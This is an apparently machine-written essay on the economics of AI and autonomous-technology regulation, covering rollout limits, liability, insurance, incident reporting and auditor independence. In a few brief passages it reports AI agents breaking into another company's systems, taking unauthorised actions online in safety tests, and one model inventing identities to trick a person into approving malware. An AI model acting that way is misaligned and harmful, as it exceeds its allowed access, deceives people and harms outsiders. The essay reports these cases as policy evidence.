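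The result applies to taxes that charge the same amount for each additional user. A tax that confiscated all revenue from a test of the wrong size would also work, but it would in effect be a limit on test size. The case for regulation is stronger if customers overlook harm to themselves, because they will then pay more for the product, which makes immediate release more profitable.

### Limits that grow with the evidence

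A single test followed by a yes-or-no decision is a very simple staged rollout. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) model a developer that expands step by step and privately learns more than the regulator does. In the single-test model, everyone sees the test results. Developers often have private knowledge, as METR's reviews of Anthropic showed.

The paper's preferred policy is a limit on how far the developer may expand, with no tax below it. The regulator raises the limit when its own evidence is reassuring and holds or lowers it when the evidence is worrying. Because the developer is untaxed below the limit, it can respond freely to bad news. The developer is more willing to take risks than the regulator, so any evidence that makes it want to stop would make the regulator want to stop too.

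The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism". Suppose a developer will continue if it thinks the chance of serious harm is below 30%, while the regulator would accept only 10%. The developer starts at 32%, and a few uneventful trials bring its estimate down to 28%. It now continues, though a regulator who had seen the same trials would still stop. Without those trials the developer would have stopped too, so a little evidence can leave the public worse off than no evidence.

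Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) also includes learning that comes only with time. The regulator limits how much the developer can expand in each period and adjusts the limit as evidence arrives. In the earlier home-robot example, a test that takes about eight years in 50 homes would take 15 days in 10,000 homes, but only the slower test would reveal a joint that tends to fail after three years. Waiting also gives people time to find ways to reduce the harm.

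Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best worst-case result, whatever the developer learns and however much more risk it is willing to take than society. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. However, a policy chosen for the worst case can give up large benefits when that case is unlikely. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not specify what the numerical limits should be, who should set them or how to enforce them. They also think the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight.

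### Whether learning favours faster or slower adoption

Economists disagree about whether uncertainty is a reason to adopt a technology slowly or quickly, and much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a possible disaster as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology, so in their model using it early adds risk without adding information.

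In the model's worked example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Half the industries that have adopted the technology cannot give it up once a disaster occurs. The best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption.

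If the technology improves faster, the best path takes almost 60 years. This follows from the assumption that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and that the damage exceeds the benefits. In industries where the damage would be small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harm is discovered only through use and that the chance of discovering it equals the share of the population that adopts. The table applies Gans's model to a technology that brings $1 of benefit per user in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also causes $4 of damage. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. The laboratory in the last column has a 50% chance of detecting a harmful technology. Each entry is the share of people who should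 adopt in the first period.

| Chance that the technology is harmful | No way to learn | Learning through use, reversible | Learning through use, irreversible | Learning in a laboratory, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Everyone | Everyone | 69% | No one yet |
| 27% | No one | Everyone | 45% | No one yet |
| 35% | No one | Everyone | No one | No one yet |

These figures come directly from the model's payoffs, because some of the formulas in the January 2024 manuscript do not follow from them.

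When people can give a technology up, learning through use is a reason to adopt it, even if the technology will probably bring a loss at first. If adoption is irreversible, this learning makes an optimist more cautious and can persuade a mild pessimist to try the technology on part of the population. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's article, concludes that there is "no reason to delay", but that is true only when adoption is reversible.

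Gans makes an extreme assumption about learning, which in the terms of the first model sets κ equal to the whole population and α equal to 1. Waymo was able to show that its cars had fewer injury crashes with 271 million driverless miles, less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. Showing a 20% reduction in deaths would take 11.3 billion miles, which is still only about 0.4% of a year's driving. If a small group can reveal the harm, the need to learn is a reason to run a good test rather than let everyone adopt.

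Some harms appear only when many people use a product, such as attacks on a popular browser agent or traffic problems in a city full of robotaxis. Gans makes a similar point about education, where short studies of AI might detect students' loss of motivation but miss later benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption fits harms that emerge over time or that researchers can discover without a large release. They acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, and suggest experiments in a few industries.

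### One developer, a reversible release and a competent regulator

The model of required tests has only one developer. Adding a rival could shrink the test, because the developer would expect to earn less afterwards. If a competitor would take half of the later profit, Λ would fall by half. With κ at 20,000, the test group would drop from 5,000 people to 1,250 and the chance of learning from 50% to 25%. But competition also lowers today's price, which makes releasing without a test less attractive. However, if the first company to launch keeps most of the customers, early sales are worth more than their price, and skipping the test becomes more attractive. The overall effect of competition is therefore uncertain in theory, as it is in the histories of Uber, Cruise and Tesla.

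Limits are also harder to set when there are several developers. Ten companies with 5,000 testers each would expose 50,000 people, and if their products relied on the same AI model, the later tests might reveal little new. Foreign developers may be outside the regulator's reach. Marginal Revolution's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a blog post responding to Acemoglu and Lensman, argues that the case for moving faster is stronger when rival nations have "less aligned" values. The argument depends on whether moving faster at home would reduce the harm from foreign products, which is uncertain.

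In the model, withdrawing a product ends all further harm. This is roughly true of robotaxis, which a company can take off the road overnight, as Cruise did, but not of an AI model that people have downloaded. Guerreiro and colleagues treat an irreversible release as a case in which the second period has no weight. A test then has no value, so the regulator either allows or forbids the release.

That goes too far for many products. A hospital may be unable to remove a system once its staff depend on it, but a regulator can still stop it from spreading to other hospitals. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a developer can stop expanding but cannot go back, so their limits suit this situation better. In a commentary, Gans (2024) recommends making AI adoption easier to reverse, which would make every test more useful.

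The regulator's competence may be the hardest assumption to satisfy. Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so in their model a cautious regulator cannot be wrong. But if the developer's optimism is justified, the regulator's caution delays a good product for nothing. The regulator also has to estimate κ, α and Λ. If it allows 5,000 testers because it thinks κ is 20,000, but κ is actually 80,000, the chance of learning is 25% instead of 50%. If it underestimates Λ by half, it allows only a quarter of the testers it should.

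The FAA has been slow to certify delivery drones, and California sets mileage minimums without a benchmark. Both cases suggest that regulators struggle with simpler tasks than setting a limit that grows with the evidence. Such a limit is harder to administer because someone has to interpret the evidence at each step. Koh and Sanguanmoo conclude that regulatory expertise is important. Large companies may also try to shape the rules in their favor, a risk that Guerreiro and colleagues mention but do not model.

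In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than advance restrictions in many situations. Guerreiro and colleagues agree that this approach can work well if developers know much more than regulators, both have similar views of the risks, and courts can trace the harm to the company that caused it.

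## Liability, insurance and public money as ways to pay for evidence

If a company must pay for harm after it happens, no regulator has to decide how large a test should be. This works only if the company can pay and the victim can prove what happened. Insurance, shared funds and compulsory audits can fill some of these gaps, but several of these change who pays without producing much new evidence.

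### Liability and companies that cannot pay

Suppose a product has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 million of damage. The developer could spend $200,000 to run a test and fix the faults it reveals, which would halve that chance. This would prevent $500,000 of expected damage a year, so a developer that had to pay for all the damage would run the test voluntarily.

A developer with few assets would not. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because they cannot lose more than they have. The effect depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a developer pays for any harm its product causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. The table shows what the $200,000 test would save uninsured developers of different sizes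 if courts accepted the test as proper care.

| Developer's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does the developer run the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $50,000 | $100,000 | Under neither rule |
| $30 million | $150,000 | $300,000 | Only under negligence |
| $100 million | $500,000 | $1 million | Under both rules |

A negligence rule gives the stronger incentive because a developer that takes proper care owes nothing if an accident happens. But courts have to decide how much testing is enough, and nobody has settled whether that means 3,000 or 300,000 failure-free runs of a software agent.

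The incentive weakens further when victims struggle to prove what caused the harm. If they could prove it in only one case in four, the test would save even the $100 million developer just $125,000 under strict liability, so the developer would skip it. Proof is especially hard with software agents because the underlying model, the company that adapted it, the user's instructions and an attacker's hidden text may all contribute to the same mistake. Developers may also be reluctant to look for faults because they worry that their test records will help a victim show they knew about one.

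### Who is liable now

No federal law in the United States determines who pays when a driverless car injures someone, so victims rely on state laws about negligence and defective products. A robotaxi company is usually an obvious defendant, since it runs the service and nobody is at the wheel. California requires developers to show that they can pay at least $5 million in damages, but the reported settlement in the Cruise case was larger.

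Responsibility is harder to divide when a person supervises the software. In 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third to blame for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, and ordered it to pay more than $240 million, mostly in punitive damages (also mentioned in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Underwriting Brake*, 2026). At a taxi fare of $2 a mile, the award would pay for about 120 million test miles. Verdicts this large could make testing look cheap to a company of Tesla's size, but they would bankrupt a start-up.

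A 2018 British law gives victims a simpler route to payment. The insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the victim and can then claim against the manufacturer if the car was defective. An insurer that handles thousands of claims is better placed than an injured pedestrian to prove a software fault.

For software agents, who pays for a loss depends largely on the contract. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, though OpenAI covers some copyright claims separately. A business that pays $6,000 a year and loses $500,000 because of an agent's mistake could therefore recover about 1% of its loss. Outsiders harmed by an agent have no such contract with its developer. After OpenAI's agents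 broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for full logs and $100 million worth of computing for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the dispute.

The European Union withdrew a proposed law on AI liability in 2025. Its revised product liability rules, which apply from December 9, 2026, cover software, but CSIS quotes a law professor who thinks they keep the limits that made the old rules ineffective.

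Liability is therefore most likely to increase testing at wealthy robotaxi companies, whose crashes are easy to trace. Elsewhere, customers and bystanders often end up paying. Even a wealthy developer may test too little if it is too optimistic about its product. This is one reason Guerreiro and colleagues favour requiring tests over taxing harm.

A state could require developers to hold enough assets to cover the worst accident, but that would also exclude some worthwhile businesses. In Shavell's example, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage, but the risk is so small that the expected loss is only $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would shut out an operator willing to pay that expected loss. Compulsory insurance would let the operator pay it as a premium.

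### How a premium could reward testing

An insurer that charges less for well-tested products gives developers a reason to test. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 tasks a year and each harmful action costs $1,000. A cautious insurer sets the premium by the highest rate of harm still plausible after testing. After 3,000 test runs without a harmful action, that rate is 1 in 1,000, so the premium is $100,000. After 30,000 such runs, the premium falls to $10,000.

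The additional 27,000 runs save $90,000 a year in premiums. At 3 cents each they cost $810, so a developer with a simple agent would pay for them. At $10 each they cost $270,000, which would take three years to recover, and the developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Savings on premiums alone would not pay for the more expensive test.

The incentive also depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell considers an electricity company with $200 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could do $1 billion of damage. If the law requires full insurance and the insurer can check the company's precautions, the company takes proper care. If the insurer can't check, the company may skip inspections and staff training, because the insurer will pay for an accident and the premium stays the same. Without insurance, the company would at least have its own $200 million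 at stake. Compulsory cover can therefore reduce testing, even though it makes victims more likely to be compensated.

Some premiums already depend on how people use autonomous systems. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) describes charges that rise with exposure. In January 2026, the insurer Lemonade began offering Tesla owners in Arizona about 50% off its per-mile rate when Full Self-Driving is on, according to Bloomberg Government's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026). Lemonade has since extended the offer to three more states. EMARKETER's *Lemonade’s Tesla discount tests a new model for auto insurance* puts the average premium for an electric car at $3,159 a year. If the whole premium depended on mileage, an owner who used the software for half of their miles would save about $790 a year.

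Lemonade bases the discount on Tesla's data, which measures the safety of the software and the supervising driver together. The discount goes to customers who use the software, so it doesn't pay Tesla for testing, although cheaper insurance may help Tesla sell subscriptions. The insurance claims Lemonade receives will provide a separate check on Tesla's figures, because Lemonade will lose money if the software is less safe than they suggest.

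That check is quick for minor damage but slow for serious injuries. If drivers make five claims per million miles and an automated system halves that rate, an insurer needs about 4 million miles to confirm the improvement with 95% confidence and 80% power. About 400 customers could together drive that far in a year. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the human rate in Waymo's cities is 0.21 per million miles, so the same test would take about 93 million miles. The insurers' association NAMIC is still waiting for loss data on automated miles, as Washington reported.

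### Insurers leave, and a few arrive

Losses from AI software are even harder to price. CSIS cites losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars for a wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Insurers often cannot see which models a customer uses or how staff supervise them. Insurance also usually depends on customers' losses being largely independent, and insurers fear that one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once.

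Many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard insurance wording, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. More than 60 insurers have applied to use AI exclusions, and state regulators have reportedly approved over 80% of requests. W.R. Berkley's much broader version excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover if a victim's lawsuit merely mentions AI. In July, Verisk said it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

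An insurer that applies to use the exclusion may not go on to use it; AIG, for one, said it had no plans to. Many older policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports an industry estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies not designed for them.

A few companies have started selling insurance for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with a safety standard, audits that try to make agents fail, and insurance priced according to how safe the system is (Fortune, 2025). It now offers up to $50 million in cover per customer and requires tests every quarter. Munich Re instead agrees a target for a model's accuracy and pays if performance falls below it.

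AIUC's model comes closest to paying for evidence through premiums, but Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* objects that data is not independent when the insurer is also the evaluator. An insurer that has to pay claims at least has a financial reason not to approve a dangerous agent. The larger problem is scale, since $50 million is small compared with a $1.5 billion settlement.

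CSIS fears that insurance exclusions will make many uses of AI impractical. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries are exaggerated and expect a separate market for AI cover to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and its history gives little reason to expect that insurance will improve testing. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding good security.

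Pooling could help with losses too large for any insurer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the industry study behind the 90% estimate, argues that cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. One of its proposals, based on US nuclear insurance, would start with roughly $500 million of private cover, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions, with government money above that. If five developers shared the pool equally, each would pay a fifth of any pooled loss, whoever caused it. This would weaken each developer's reason to test its own agents but give it a reason to care whether the others test theirs.

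### Why companies wait for a rival's evidence

Evidence can help companies that did not pay for it. Suppose a $3 million study of attacks on browser agents would save each of five developers $1 million. The group would gain $2 million, but no developer would pay for the study alone. If all five split the cost equally, each would pay $600,000 and gain $400,000. Yet each would do better by refusing to pay and reading the results after the other four had paid. If enough developers tried this *free-riding*, the study would never happen.

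Waymo's safety record can reassure Tesla's customers about driverless cars in general, even though it doesn't show that a Tesla is safe. A developer that expects competitors to benefit in this way has less reason to publish its results, and somewhat less reason to run the test.

Governments can avoid free-riding by paying for tests with taxes. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. If the runs were independent, this implies a rate of about 4% to 15% under those conditions. A public body can run tests that companies would prefer to avoid, and it can publish the results. Public testing adds evidence if companies keep up their own, but if they cut back and rely on the government's, taxpayers merely pay for testing that companies used to fund. The tests can also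 expose outsiders to harm. In one of the institute's runs, a model invented identities to trick a person into approving a software update that concealed malware.

### Sharing reports of accidents and near misses

Required reporting makes every company contribute to a shared body of evidence. Suppose ten robotaxi companies each drive 10 million miles a year, and a dangerous situation arises once every 100 million miles. Each company has about a 10% chance of encountering it in a year, but the chance that at least one of them will is 63%. If that company reports it, the other nine can simulate the situation without waiting for their own accident. Cruise's report of how its car dragged a pedestrian could help competitors do this.

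Companies may hide near misses if reporting them could lead to punishment. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation since 1976. The system receives tens of thousands of reports a year, removes names from them, and gives the people who file them some protection from penalties. CSIS recommends a similar voluntary database for AI, and mandatory reporting of severe incidents in fields such as healthcare.

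Illinois's new AI law requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. In the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, these include deaths and injuries after a loss of control, and cases in which a model deceives its developer in ways that materially increase the risk of catastrophe. A costly break-in that hurts nobody might not count. The reports are confidential, and the state's annual summaries, due from 2029, will combine and anonymise them. This protects companies, but the summaries may omit the details a rival needs to reproduce a fault. To calculate an incident rate, insurers would also need to know how many tasks the agents had completed.

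### Paying victims without proving fault

In the mid-1980s, lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine led several US manufacturers to stop making it. Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation programme funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. Victims do not have to prove the manufacturer was at fault. If a listed injury follows a vaccine within a set time, the programme normally presumes the vaccine caused it. For rotavirus vaccines, the listed injuries include intussusception, the bowel blockage described earlier, if it occurs within three weeks of vaccination.

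The tax on three doses of RotaTeq raises $2.25 per infant, or $225,000 per 100,000 infants. If a rotavirus vaccine causes between one and six extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants, the tax raises between $37,500 and $225,000 per case. The money goes into a fund for all covered vaccines, so the tax on one vaccine does not have to pay for all of that vaccine's claims.

The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program spreads the cost of injuries among everyone who buys vaccines and has helped to keep manufacturers in the market. It does little to encourage testing, because the tax that funds it is the same however safe the vaccine is, and the law also makes it harder to sue. Vaccine makers run large trials mainly because the FDA requires them. A similar fund for household robots, without any required trials, could leave developers with less reason to test than they have now.

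Charging by safety record would preserve the incentive. If a fund paid an average of $100,000 per injury crash, a company whose cars matched Waymo's record of 0.67 such crashes per million miles would need to pay about 7 cents a mile. A company whose cars crashed as often as human drivers in the same cities would need to pay about 38 cents. A new company would have no record, so the fund could start it at a high rate and lower the rate as safe miles accumulated.

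### When the audited company pays the auditor

From 2028, Illinois will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins note that California and New York have no equivalent requirement. The Illinois auditor will check whether the developer has followed the law and its own safety framework, and will assess its internal controls. The audit doesn't measure how often a model causes harm, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework.

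The developer chooses and pays the auditor. CSIS says Illinois sets no standards for independence, but McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes rules in the bill against financial ties and payment that depends on the result. Even under those rules, a critical auditor risks losing future work, worth $18 million if an audit costs $2 million a year and the developer might otherwise renew the contract for nine more years. The developer must publish the report but can redact parts of it, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that the state has no explicit right to see the full version.

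The best evidence on this conflict comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants there. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their auditors, sometimes less than an honest audit would have cost. Independent readings showed that 29% of these audits falsely reported pollution as within the limit.

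For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers rechecked a random sample of readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. False passes fell by 80%, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The researchers tested these changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

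Gujarat already certified its auditors, threatened to remove them for false reports and limited each firm to three consecutive years at a plant, but those safeguards were not enough. This weakens the case for relying on licensed verifiers, which CSIS recommends in a study sponsored by Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea. Connecticut plans to license up to five verifiers from July 2027. Illinois could go further by collecting a fee from developers, assigning auditors itself and paying others to recheck some of their work. But pollution audits are easier to recheck than AI audits, because engineers agree on how to measure pollution.

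### The cost to small companies

A required test costs about the same no matter how many users a company has. A $3 million test adds $3 per user for a company with a million users and $300 for one with 10,000. Large companies may therefore welcome requirements that keep out smaller competitors. Tests can also delay products that would save lives, as RAND argued for self-driving cars. In Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* (2024), the economist Sergio Rebelo compares testing every trivial change to running a new clinical trial because an aspirin changed colour.

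Rebelo proposes letting a regulator exempt products that differ little from existing ones, while keeping developers liable if something goes wrong. This would avoid many pointless tests, but small changes to software can have large effects, so the regulator would have to judge more than how much code had changed. Illinois instead exempts smaller companies from its audits. This lowers their costs, but liability deters companies with few assets the least, and a start-up's agent can do as much damage per task as a large company's.

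The evidence required could grow with exposure, as in a staged rollout. A start-up with 1,000 customers would then need only a modest test and enough insurance for a small release. Public test sites and shared studies would reduce the fixed cost for everyone. Neither approach would help much with a product that could cause a catastrophe at its first customer.
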